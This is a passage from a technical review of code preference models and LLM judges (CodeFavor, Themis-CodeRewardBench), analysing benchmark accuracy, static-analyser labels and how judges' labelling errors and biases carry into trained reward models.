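CodeFavor's small models were almost as accurate as the critic that labelled their training data. On efficiency, though, training them as classifiers usually improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. Compared with the base models without this training, accuracy rose by 6.4 points for Mistral Nemo, 1.1 for Llama 3 and 0.2 for Gemma 2, and fell by 1.8 for Mistral 7B. The versions that write an explanation gained more, between 3.1 and 10.7 points.

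The strongest argument for the small classifiers is their low cost. If a panel of developers costs $6.10 per pair, the Mistral Nemo classifier would cost about $0.00005 per pair, based on their relative costs. Judging a million pairs would then cost about $50 with the classifier, $1,700 with Llama-3-70B and $60,000 with Llama-3.1-405B. For a one-off dataset of CodeFavor's size, the classifier would save only about $100 compared with Llama-3-70B. The saving matters when a preference model runs constantly, as when it supplies a training reward. These 2024 estimates exclude the cost of training the classifier.

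### Models that would not decide

Before training, Gemma-2-9B scored 52.7% on security. The "±47.3" printed beside the score is the portion that came from undecided answers, which earn half a point each. Gemma was therefore undecided on 94.6% of the pairs (196 of 207) and chose the secure program in the other 11.

The same calculation gives the answers of all four base models, which the table compares with the errors of the merged CodeFavor classifiers.

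| Base model | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 196 | 0 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 143 | 39 | 25 | 9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 156 | 31 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 186 | 2 | 19 | 10 |

Training removed a good share of the outright errors made by the other three models. Gemma went from almost never answering to always answering, because a classifier has to give an answer.

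Random guessing would not have raised Gemma's score, since a guess also earns half a point on average. Gemma must either have been able to identify the safer programs before training or have learned to during it. It probably could in many cases before training, because all 11 of its answers were right and Llama 3 8B scored 90.3% with no training. Comparing the probabilities that the untrained Gemma gives to "A" and "B" would show how often it could, but Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

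CodeFavor's most quoted result, an improvement of "up to 28.8%" in average accuracy, also comes from Gemma. It is the relative gain of Gemma's explaining version, which rose from 60.1% to 77.4%. Security accounts for 84% of that gain. The other base models' best gains were between 9% and 16%.

The paper's text also reports that training improved Gemma's security score by up to 89%, but its table shows smaller gains. The score rose from 52.7% to 92.3% for the classifier (a relative gain of 75%) and to 96.6% for the explaining version (a relative gain of 83%).

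Large models also sometimes fail to choose between two pieces of code. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3% on security, but it was undecided on 113 pairs, even though the prompt asked for a definite answer, and right on 91 of the other 94. A low score on this test can therefore reflect undecided answers rather than wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this indecision may be a deliberate safety feature.

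### A larger test with lower scores

Themis-CodeRewardBench has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Paul and colleagues built it from existing datasets and GitHub commits they mined themselves. Of its 991 security pairs, 769 come from commits, 173 from CodePrefBench and 49 from three smaller collections. Most of the 1,309 speed pairs are programming-problem solutions with measured running times, and 238 come from commits.

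Paul and colleagues tested 45 existing reward models. On security, 37 of them scored between 50% and 75%. On speed, 37 scored between 55% and 67%, after rounding. The table shows the accuracy, in %, of four of these models and three from the Themis family.

| Model | Speed | Security | Security: CodePrefBench pairs | Security: commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 84.95 | 94.55 | 95.95 | 94.02 |
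| Themis-RM-14B | 86.10 | 95.36 | 96.53 | 95.19 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 79.98 | 87.69 | 86.71 | 87.65 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 67.07 | 78.30 | 80.92 | 77.37 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 64.63 | 74.97 | 65.90 | 76.20 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 61.30 | 73.26 | 60.12 | 75.42 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 55.54 | 57.62 | 46.24 | 59.30 |

Athene-RM-70B was the best existing model on efficiency and security, but the smallest Themis model beat it on both with less than a hundredth as many parameters. Among the largest Themis models, size made no clear difference on these criteria. Themis-RM-32B was the most accurate on the whole benchmark, but the 14B model did slightly better on efficiency and security.

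### Why the same pairs look easy and hard

Results on the 173 reused pairs suggest that the low scores are mainly due to the models. General-purpose LLMs had scored high on the full set of 207 pairs, but nearly all existing scalar reward models scored between 46% and 81% on the reused ones. Several of these reward models scored lower on the CodePrefBench pairs than on the commits, including Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which scored 15 points lower.

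The gap between LLM judges and reward models is clearest when both come from the same model. Llama 3 8B, used as a judge with no extra training, scored 90.3% on CodePrefBench's security pairs, while four reward models built on it scored only 64% to 73% on the reused pairs. Llama 3 8B can evidently recognize a good deal of insecure code, but the usual reward model training doesn't make the score reflect that ability.

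A likely reason is that the prompt tells an LLM judge to compare two programs on security, while most existing reward models learned to score general helpfulness or correctness. A vulnerability is only one of many things that could affect a reward model's score. CodeFavor's classifiers dropped to 74% and 83% on security when the criterion was left empty, which is close to the results of the better reward models.

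Training on many pairs that differ in security seems to matter most for accuracy on security. The Themis models score one program at a time too, so that can't be the main obstacle for the less accurate models. The wording of the prompt isn't enough to explain the Themis models' lead either, since the version of Themis-RM-8B trained without any criterion prompts still scored 91.93% on security.

The Themis results don't include the large general-purpose LLMs that did best on CodePrefBench. Those LLMs may judge the commits almost as accurately as they judged GPT-4o's fixes. The benchmark shows that most reward models judge security badly, but it can't show whether the task is hard for LLMs in general until someone tests those models on it.

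There is a similar but smaller gap on efficiency. Both benchmarks take efficiency pairs from EvalPerf. On the 212 pairs that Paul and colleagues use, Athene-RM-70B scored 74.53% and Themis-RM-32B scored 86.32%. The large LLMs of 2024 scored 76% to 81% on CodePrefBench's 352 pairs, but the two benchmarks select different pairs, so a difference of a few points means little.

### What the analyser's labels are worth

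The security scores on CodePrefBench can be no more accurate than the analyser behind them, the Insecure Code Detector. It has about 189 rules covering 50 CWE weakness types, and it looks for insecure practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) checked it against 50 LLM-written programs per language that they had labelled by hand. Of the programs it flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79% of the insecure programs (its recall).

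If that precision applied to CodePrefBench, about eight of the 207 "insecure" programs would be false alarms. Missed vulnerabilities matter more, because GPT-4o's fix counts as secure once the warning disappears. Bhatt and colleagues report that LLMs wrote flagged code about 30% of the time. At that rate, with a recall of 79%, roughly one unflagged program in nine would still be insecure.

The recall figure is also inflated because Bhatt and colleagues built their tasks from open-source code that the tool had already flagged. The tasks therefore tend to elicit the mistakes that its rules cover. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with independent security checks on working programs written by three LLMs. The tools caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs on RiskyPy, a benchmark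 whose tasks were chosen because analysers flag the solutions. They caught only 4% to 6% on SecEvalPlus, which uses security tests and does not select tasks this way.

False alarms were common too. On RiskyPy, 48% to 61% of the flagged programs were insecure, hardly more than the 46% to 58% among all working programs. The share among flagged programs is far below the 96% that Bhatt and colleagues measured, partly because they counted insecure practices, whereas the LLM judge used for RiskyPy had to decide whether an attacker could exploit the program in its context.

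People disagree about which programs meet that stricter standard. Two experienced software engineers labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues and agreed on 33. One called 30 secure and the other 17. A preference model can't be expected to match such labels 99% of the time. Near-perfect scores are possible on CodePrefBench because an analyser applies the same rules to every program.

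The same experiments tested having a model rewrite code until the warnings stop, the method GPT-4o used to make the secure half of each pair. On RiskyPy, feedback from an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. Some of the rewritten programs no longer worked. Liu and colleagues don't describe checking whether GPT-4o's fixed programs still worked, and a fix that broke the program would still pass the analyser.

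GPT-4o's record in writing secure code is another reason for doubt. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote, then criticised and improved. Only 61% were secure. The tasks differed from those in CodePrefBench, so the figure can't be applied to it directly.

Even so, most of the 207 labels are probably right. The chosen program only has to be safer than the rejected one, and replacing `os.popen` with a safe call is an improvement even if another flaw remains. The larger problem is that the test has no pairs made from flaws the analyser misses, which is where a preference model would be most useful. Every rejected program contains a pattern the analyser recognises, so the analyser would score 100%. A model that scores 99% has nearly matched the analyser on the flaws the analyser can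 find.

Authorship may also inflate the security scores. GPT-4o wrote the safer program in every security pair, and the other came from open-source code, so a judge that favored LLM-written code would do well. On correctness, where a person wrote the right program and an LLM the wrong one, the same bias would lower the score. The results fit this pattern, since the LLM judges did very well on security and scored only 55% to 69% on correctness. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because CodeFavor's classifiers were much less accurate on security when the criterion was left empty. A simple control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the insecure programs too, with instructions to keep the flaw.

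### An instruction that gave the wrong answer

The pair about SHA-1, an outdated hash, comes from a CyberSecEval task whose original instruction asked for a "SHA1 hash". Given that wording, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the program that used SHA-1 to one that used SHA-256, a stronger replacement. This choice was an error according to the analyser's label.

The fault arose because Bhatt and colleagues had an LLM turn each piece of insecure code into an instruction, and a faithful description of insecure code can include the insecure part. In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues (2024) found explicit references to insecure practices in 23.5% of the benchmark's instructions. One asked for an array of random numbers in C made with the standard function `rand()`, and the analyser flags any use of that function. When these instructions were removed, the measured performance of code-writing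 models improved by 8.3% to 13.1%.

At that rate, about 49 of CodePrefBench's 207 pairs would have had the same fault. Liu and colleagues avoided it by having GPT-4o write an instruction for each pair that favours neither program. With the new wording, most models chose SHA-256. Gemini 1.5 Pro still judged the programs equal, citing a timing attack that is possible in theory but matters much less than the choice of hash.

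The repair makes the labels fairer but removes a difficult kind of case. For example, a programmer may need SHA-1 to work with an old system, and then a secure program that ignores the instruction is useless. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark CWEval tests both the function and the security of each program, criticise CyberSecEval for unclear specifications and for not assessing the two together. CodePrefBench fixes the unclear specifications but still doesn't assess function and security together.

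### When the test resembles the training data

The labels on the Themis commits depend on accepted changes and the agreement of several LLMs, not on an analyser. Paul and colleagues don't report that security specialists checked a sample. If all the LLMs misjudge a change in the same way, the label is wrong. If they fail to see why a subtle fix matters, the pair is left out of the benchmark, which makes it easier for any model that misses the same kinds of fix.

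The training commits come from other projects and earlier years, but they were found with the same search terms and rated by LLMs with the same instructions, so a model can gain accuracy by learning what the LLMs tend to approve. The chosen program in every commit pair is also the newer version, so a model might learn to recognise newer-looking code.

On readability, Themis-RM-32B scored 90.23% on the mined commits but only 59.38% on 128 pairs from another collection, which used the analyser CodeQL to verify the improvements. Most existing reward models scored around 50% on that collection, so its pairs may be unusual. Still, the 31-point drop is a reason not to treat the commit score as a general measure of skill.

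Accuracy on security shows no such drop. Outside the commits, Themis-RM-32B was right on 214 of 222 pairs, or 96.4%. But 173 of those pairs are from CodePrefBench and use GPT-4o's fixes, and the Themis training data includes more than 39,000 security pairs with model-written fixes. The best independent evidence comes from two small collections of real vulnerabilities and their patches, where the model was right on 21 of 22 pairs. That result is encouraging, but with so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to nearly 100%.

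Training on pairs from a dataset clearly helps the smallest model judge speed on that dataset. Two of the benchmark's speed datasets, Pie4Perf and ECCO, also supplied training pairs, while EvalPerf did not. The table compares Themis-RM-0.6B with a Skywork reward model built on the same base model, and also includes the largest Themis model.

| Model | Pie4Perf | ECCO | EvalPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
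| Themis-RM-0.6B | 82.39 | 82.46 | 69.81 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 60.65 | 61.65 | 64.62 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 82.83 | 83.46 | 86.32 |

The small Themis model led the Skywork model by more than 20 points on the two familiar datasets but by only five on EvalPerf. The 32B model did at least as well on EvalPerf as on the others, so its skill seems more general. The appendix lists its score on the speed commits as 98.34%, which is probably a misprint, because its overall score of 84.95% implies about 90%.

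There seem to be no published results on either benchmark for the strongest models of late 2026. CodePrefBench's security pairs would be too easy to test them well, since models from 2024 already made almost no mistakes on them. A better test could use the newer benchmarks for code-writing models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists several that run both functional and security tests, including SusVibes, with 186 Python tasks, and SecRepoBench, with 318 tasks in C and C++. Each pair would contain one program that passes both sets of tests and one that passes only the functional tests, so the security label would not depend on an analyser's rules or on agreement between LLMs.

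## How errors of LLM judges pass into preference models

Llama-3-70B, CodeFavor's critic, made or confirmed every label in the training data, so the classifier can learn its mistakes. A model can learn the right answer from data with scattered wrong labels, but if the critic regularly misjudges one kind of code, the model learns the wrong answer for that kind. Experiments on factual questions show this fairly directly, but the evidence for code is still indirect.

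### What judges get wrong

Liu and colleagues examined some of the wrong verdicts on CodePrefBench and found that LLM judges tend to focus on one part of a program and overlook the rest. Some mistakes are misreadings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated both programs in the `exec` pair as calling `exec`, though only one did, and it preferred that one. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the two `ps` programs equally secure because it treated `subprocess.run` as open to the same attack as `os.popen`.

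LLM judges sometimes lack knowledge about efficiency that the code doesn't show. DeepSeek V2.5 preferred a hand-written counting loop to Python's much faster `str.count()`. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loop's optimisations are visible in the code, while those of the built-in function are hidden. In the pair that searches a list for a repeated item, DeepSeek accounted only for the needless copying and Claude only for the early stop, so Claude chose correctly without accounting for the whole trade-off.

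LLM judges also report bugs that don't exist. One correctness task was to extend a string into the shortest palindrome. The correct program looks for the longest ending that is already a palindrome, so it turns "abb" into "abba". The faulty one searches in the opposite direction and would produce "abbba". DeepSeek incorrectly predicted that the correct program would hit an indexing error when its counter was 0. At 0 the ending is the whole string, and an earlier line already handles that case. Claude rejected the same program for a different false reason, while the human panel chose it.

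These mistakes would damage training labels in different ways. A misreading like the one about `exec` might reverse the label on a single pair, but a judge that undervalues built-in functions could reverse the labels on many pairs that contain them. An invented bug would lead the critic to "repair" a program that already worked.

### How often judges are wrong

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight LLMs judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, then compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. It was harsher on Python, accepting 35% of the faulty functions and rejecting 54% of the correct ones. The judges saw only a description, a signature and the function, which may have made some functions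 impossible to judge properly.

Current models judge short programs much better than earlier ones did. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen with six models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model had to say whether a program met its requirement, explain any fault and propose a fix. The models in the original study rejected 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, while the newer models rejected 20.3% of the same programs under the same scoring.

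Many of those rejections turned out to be justified. One of the benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them, so all 533 of its reference solutions "passed", along with 252 programs labelled buggy. Farrag re-checked the labels with stronger tests and added Java programs, which gave a false-rejection rate of 16.0%. Counterexamples then exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed this audit. With these labels corrected, the models had rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones. The 5.9% may be slightly too low, because the search for defects focused on programs that a model had rejected.

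Asking for an explanation and a fix made the judges stricter. When asked only for a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of the correct programs. This matters for CodeFavor because Critic-Evol also asks its critic to find a weakness and write an improved version. The judges' fixes for buggy programs passed the tests in 93.1% of reviews, but when they rewrote correct programs, 28.9% of the new versions failed the tests or didn't run.

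As a rough estimate from these rates, a current critic given 100 drafts, 30 of them buggy, would make about 34 pairs. The revision would fix a real bug in 28 pairs and show no clear gain in correctness in five. In about one pair, it would break a working draft, which reverses the label. With GPT-4-turbo's error rates on Java, the critic would make about 35 pairs, 20 of them from drafts that were already correct. Llama-3-70B appears in neither study, but it dates from the same period as GPT-4-turbo.

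Neither study measured how well judges recognise insecure or slow code. That task probably depends more on knowing library functions than on following a program's logic, so the low error rates of 2026 may not apply to it.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Suppose Program B is the better program in a pair, and the judge labels pairs like it wrongly with probability ε. If the classifier gives B the probability p, its expected loss is

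loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1 − ε. The best classifier gives B a probability of 90% when 10% of the labels are wrong, and 70% when 30% are wrong. It still chooses B until the error rate reaches 50%, but its lead over even odds shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, so an error rate of 25% halves it. When the lead is small, a slight effect of order or style can change the answer.

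A consistent error has a different effect. For example, a judge might label 10,000 training pairs on security, including 500 where the correct label depends on whether a program passes text to the shell, and get 400 of the 10,000 wrong. The table compares two ways those errors could be distributed, assuming the classifier can recognise shell commands and learns the best answer for each kind of pair.

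| | Errors scattered evenly | All errors in shell pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong labels among shell pairs | 4% | 80% |
| Classifier's true accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| True accuracy on shell pairs | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on a test labelled by the same judge | 96% | 99% |

The last row shows why such an error can go unnoticed. If the same judge labels the test, the classifier that gets every shell pair wrong scores 99%, while a perfect classifier would score only 96%. A developer choosing by score would therefore pick the wrong one. A judge from another company would expose the error only if it judged shell commands more accurately.

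CodePrefBench avoids this problem for the flaws that its analyser recognises. Themis's commit pairs are more exposed to it, because LLMs vetted both the training and test commits.

Errors can also mislead the classifier at rates below 50% if they lean in one direction. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a general formula for two-way labels:

share labelled 1 = (1 − μ − ν) p + ν

Here p is the share of pairs whose correct label is 1, μ is the chance that the judge changes a 1 to a 0, and ν is the chance that it changes a 0 to a 1. Suppose 1 means that the longer program is safer, and this is true for 70% of a group of pairs. A judge that favours short code might have a μ of 0.4 and a ν of 0.1. It would then prefer the longer program in only 45% of the pairs, and a classifier that couldn't distinguish between these pairs would learn to choose the shorter program.

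A critic that overlooks a flaw does less harm than one that causes a reversed label. If Critic-Evol's critic misses a shell command in a draft, it will probably keep the command in the revision, and the classifier will learn nothing about the command from that pair and have to rely on its base model's training. For subtle security flaws, uninformative pairs like this may well be more common than reversed labels.

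### What happens when the critic changes

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the critic by varying which Llama 3 models wrote and reviewed the drafts. They trained a Mistral Nemo classifier on each resulting dataset. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on CodePrefBench in %, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Draft writer | Critic | Drafts left unrevised | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
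|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70B | 17.9 | 59.8 | 70.5 | 95.7 | 75.3 |
| 8B | 8B | 27.2 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 87.0 | 68.2 |
| 70B | 70B | 21.6 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 89.4 | 73.4 |
| Untrained Mistral Nemo | – | – | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 |

Replacing the 70B critic with the 8B model tripled the number of wrong answers on security, from 9 to 27 of the 207 pairs. On efficiency, the classifier was 11 points worse than before any training. The 8B critic produced about 11% fewer pairs, too small a difference to explain that drop. Poor training pairs are a much more likely cause.

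Llama 3 8B scored 71.9% when it compared the efficiency pairs itself, but the classifier trained on the model's revisions scored 58.8%, so the classifier didn't simply reproduce the model's judgement. Critiquing is harder than judging because a critic must write a better program as well as recognise one. If the 8B model labels its revision as more efficient but the revision is slower, the label is wrong, even if the model could have ranked the two programs correctly side by side.

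Liu and colleagues attribute the higher share of unrevised drafts to LLMs' tendency to favour their own writing. The numbers fit that explanation but don't establish it. The 8B and 70B critics reviewed drafts from the same model, and the 8B critic may have left more unrevised because it detected fewer faults. The 70B model's own drafts were probably better and needed fewer revisions. Using an 8B critic from another company would separate self-preference from a weaker ability to find faults.

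Other results suggest that preference models don't simply copy their critic. The critic, Llama-3-70B, averaged 76.1% on CodePrefBench, and four of the eight default CodeFavor models beat it, the best with 77.7%. All eight beat it on correctness, where it scored 55.7%. Scattered mistakes in the critic's labels would partly cancel out during training, and commits also supplied some information that the critic didn't have to invent. But commits can't fully explain the higher correctness scores, because the Mistral Nemo classifier trained on critiques alone scored 59.8%.

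A preference model can outperform its critic overall and still make some of the same errors. In the `exec` pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a CodeFavor classifier both chose the insecure program, but the classifier can't have learned this error from Claude, which was not CodeFavor's critic. The same is true of the palindrome task, where Claude, DeepSeek and a CodeFavor classifier all chose the faulty program. Models can also make the same error because some pairs are difficult for most models and because models from different companies learn from similar code.

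One could test whether the classifier inherited the critic's errors by comparing the two models' errors pair by pair. The critic, Llama-3-70B, was wrong on about 276 of the 660 correctness pairs, and the classifier, the merged Mistral Nemo model, on about 277. If their errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on about 116 of the same pairs. A larger overlap might only mean that some pairs are difficult, so the comparison also needs a judge of similar accuracy that was not used in the training, such as Codestral 22B. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison, although it would require no new training.

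### A judge that doubts a whole category

The clearest evidence that a judge's blind spot can pass to a model comes from factual questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small LLMs by reinforcement learning to answer a question or say "I don't know". An answer earned one point if the judge approved it and nothing if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned half a point. The judges in the main tests were strict, accepting only about a third of the answers the untrained model gave.

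Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of them correctly, but one judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions it had not seen in training, the trained model refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten most of them.

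To show that the 12 verdicts caused this, they copied another judge's decisions and changed only those 12 by hand. With none of the 12 rejected, the model refused 31% of the unseen former capitals. With four rejected, it refused 85%, even though answering would still have earned more on average because the grader accepted the other eight. With all 12 rejected, it refused 97%. The judge's strictness on other questions must have contributed, but the result suggests that consistent errors can do damage even when their rate is well below 50%.

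Mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. In one control, the grader rewarded wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and the answer, so the errors had no pattern to learn. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions. On new questions it rewarded only 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance, so the model had memorised the errors without learning anything general from them.

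A code preference model could plausibly pick up a blind spot in the same way, because a call to `os.popen` is as easy to recognise as the name of a former state. But a classifier can't refuse to answer, so it would have to learn to choose the wrong program, which may take more wrong labels than learning to refuse. The reinforcement learning also gave repeated feedback on each question, grading about 40 sampled answers to it during training. When Yue and Vance tried one other kind of task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it remains unknown whether a model would pick up a blind spot there.

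### Swapping labels on purpose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how scattered errors affect scalar reward models by swapping a share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. At 10% swapped labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. The gap halved at 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Under the simple formula above, it would halve at 25%.

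The choice of labels to swap made a large difference. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. Swapping labels on the widest-gap pairs changed 23% of the smaller model's preferences, while doing so on the narrowest-gap pairs changed 40%. Swapping a random half of all labels, which leaves no information in them, changed 44%. LLM judges presumably make most of their mistakes on pairs with narrow gaps, so their errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

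The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. In code, a preference for longer responses could help or hurt security.

These results support the arithmetic, but the thresholds may not apply to code. Preferences between chatbot responses are often a matter of taste, and Wu's 50 participants agreed with only 56.1% of the dataset's original labels. A pair with a clear SQL injection flaw should be much easier to learn. The swaps on close pairs also only approximate real judge error, because critics' mistakes aren't determined by score gap.

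### Judges that favour their own students

A judge can also pass on its stylistic preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 instructions. They trained a separate copy of a smaller LLM, a "student", on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

Li and colleagues measure how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. They then average this excess over both judges and their students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the result was 23.6% with Mistral 7B students and 27.9% with Qwen 14B students. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends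 on the models involved. Programming was among the question types with more obvious bias, and mathematics showed the least.

The excess fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing responses and the students trained on those choices. This suggests that labels alone transfer less of a judge's preferences than text does. The labels-only experiment is closer to a code preference dataset, but Critic-Evol's critic supplies both labels and text because it writes every chosen program.

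A CodeFavor classifier could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a program instead of judging the code, because Llama-3-70B wrote all the chosen programs in the Critic-Evol data and Llama-3-8B wrote all the rejected ones. Differences between models' outputs can be easy to detect. A small classifier trained by Li and colleagues identified which of three student models had written a response 82.4% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

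The critic experiment weakly suggests that the classifier relies on authorship. When the 70B model wrote both programs, the classifier could no longer use this cue. Its accuracy on security, where GPT-4o wrote every safer program in the test, fell by 6.3 points, while its accuracy on correctness, where a person wrote the right program, rose by 0.9 points. The drop in security accuracy could be explained equally well by the 70B model's drafts having fewer security flaws to learn from. Having one model rewrite both programs in a uniform style before training would help distinguish these explanations.

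### Using several critics

Liu and colleagues propose using several stronger critics but don't test the idea. Its value depends on how often the critics err on the same pairs. If three critics each err on 10% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of pairs when their errors are independent, and on 10% when they all err on the same pairs.

In the experiments on factual questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped heavily, even among four judges from different companies or laboratories. When one of the four rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The LLMs that vet commits for Themis could also make overlapping mistakes.

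Voting does help with ordinary noise. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning chatbot preference data by training Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data. The table gives the average score a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's responses.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
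| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse labels that GPT-4o disputes | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of six reward models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with most of the reward models' rankings gave the highest score on all four datasets. Reversing the labels was worse than removing the pairs in every case, probably because a mistaken reversal adds a wrong label, while a mistaken removal only loses one example. The scores may overstate how well removal works, since they came from another reward model. When GPT-4o compared the responses instead, the same method came first on only one dataset.

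Removing pairs by committee vote carries another risk for security data. If a programmer correctly replaced `os.popen`, but most of the committee failed to detect the danger and preferred the shorter original, the vote would remove a correctly labeled pair of the kind needed to train the models.

### Checking labels with tests and analysers

A tool such as a test suite can catch mistakes that all LLM judges share, but only if it works. Besides the benchmark that never ran its tests, Farrag found a collection in which 35 of 40 buggy programs passed the tests released with them. Crupi and colleagues had to discard 86 of their 460 programming problems because either the reference solution failed the problem's tests or an empty or dummy function passed them.

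Showing a judge test results seems to help little. When Farrag gave the six models the results of running the examples in each requirement, false rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. On the fully corrected labels, the change was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

A judge that can run code may not run the code it is judging. In a separate test, a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed 300 programs and used commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which couldn't show whether the original was faulty. The agent caught every buggy program but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

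Comparing a program directly with its proposed fix is more useful. Jin and Chen's filter runs the two programs on tests and newly generated inputs. It withdraws a rejection if they behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter removed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, but let through 11 buggy programs that the judges had caught. For Critic-Evol, the same comparison could remove pairs in which one program is presented as more correct but both behave the same. It would not have caught the bug in the word-counting pair, because both programs share it.

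For security, developers could run an analyser on both programs in each pair and discard the pair if only the chosen program triggers a warning. This would catch a label that favoured `os.popen`, but not one that favoured code with a flaw the analyser misses.

### Clean labels and expert audits

Some correct labels from people can help a model to discount the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues train a small network to estimate the two error rates, μ and ν, for each example, using a set of clean labels equal to 5% of the data. They then adjust the loss. If both rates are 20%, for example, an answer labelled "good" contributes

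1.33 × loss("good") − 0.33 × loss("bad")

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the possible errors. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, the method raised R², the share of the variation the model explains, from −0.19 to 0.34. Using a single error rate for the whole dataset raised it only to 0.10, so much of the benefit came from estimating a separate rate for each example. The gains on two other datasets were smaller but consistent.

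The method is less promising against blind spots. It requires μ and ν to add up to less than 1, so it can strengthen a weak signal but cannot reverse a wrong one. If a judge mislabels 80% of shell pairs in both directions, the rates add up to 1.6, above this limit. Pan and colleagues also created the errors artificially, in chat and safety data. They worked with ratings of single responses and leave preference pairs to future work.

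Clean labels for 5% of CodeFavor, or about 3,100 pairs, would also take about 470 hours at nine minutes per pair, and the security pairs would need specialists. Random sampling would waste much of that effort, because a weakness that appears in 0.1% of the pairs would turn up about three times in the sample.

Auditing by type of weakness would find blind spots with less work. If specialists checked 20 pairs about shell commands and found 16 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be 56% to 94%. That would be enough to show that the critic mislabeled most of these pairs and was training the preference model toward the wrong answers. Checking 20 pairs for each of 50 weakness types would take about 150 hours. Yue and Vance recommend a similar count before training, to find which kinds of correct answers the judge tends to reject among those the model already gives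 reliably.

LLM judges can help direct an audit of labels. In Farrag's check of rejected programs, a judge had already identified the defect in 29 of the 39 programs newly confirmed as faulty. But an audit that followed only the judges' objections would miss flaws that no judge detected, so specialists would also need to examine some pairs where every judge's verdict matches the label.

After training, developers can look for an inherited blind spot by breaking down the model's test results by type of weakness. CodePrefBench's 207 security pairs are probably too few to do this for any but the most common types.

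## What happens when the models are used to rank or train code generators

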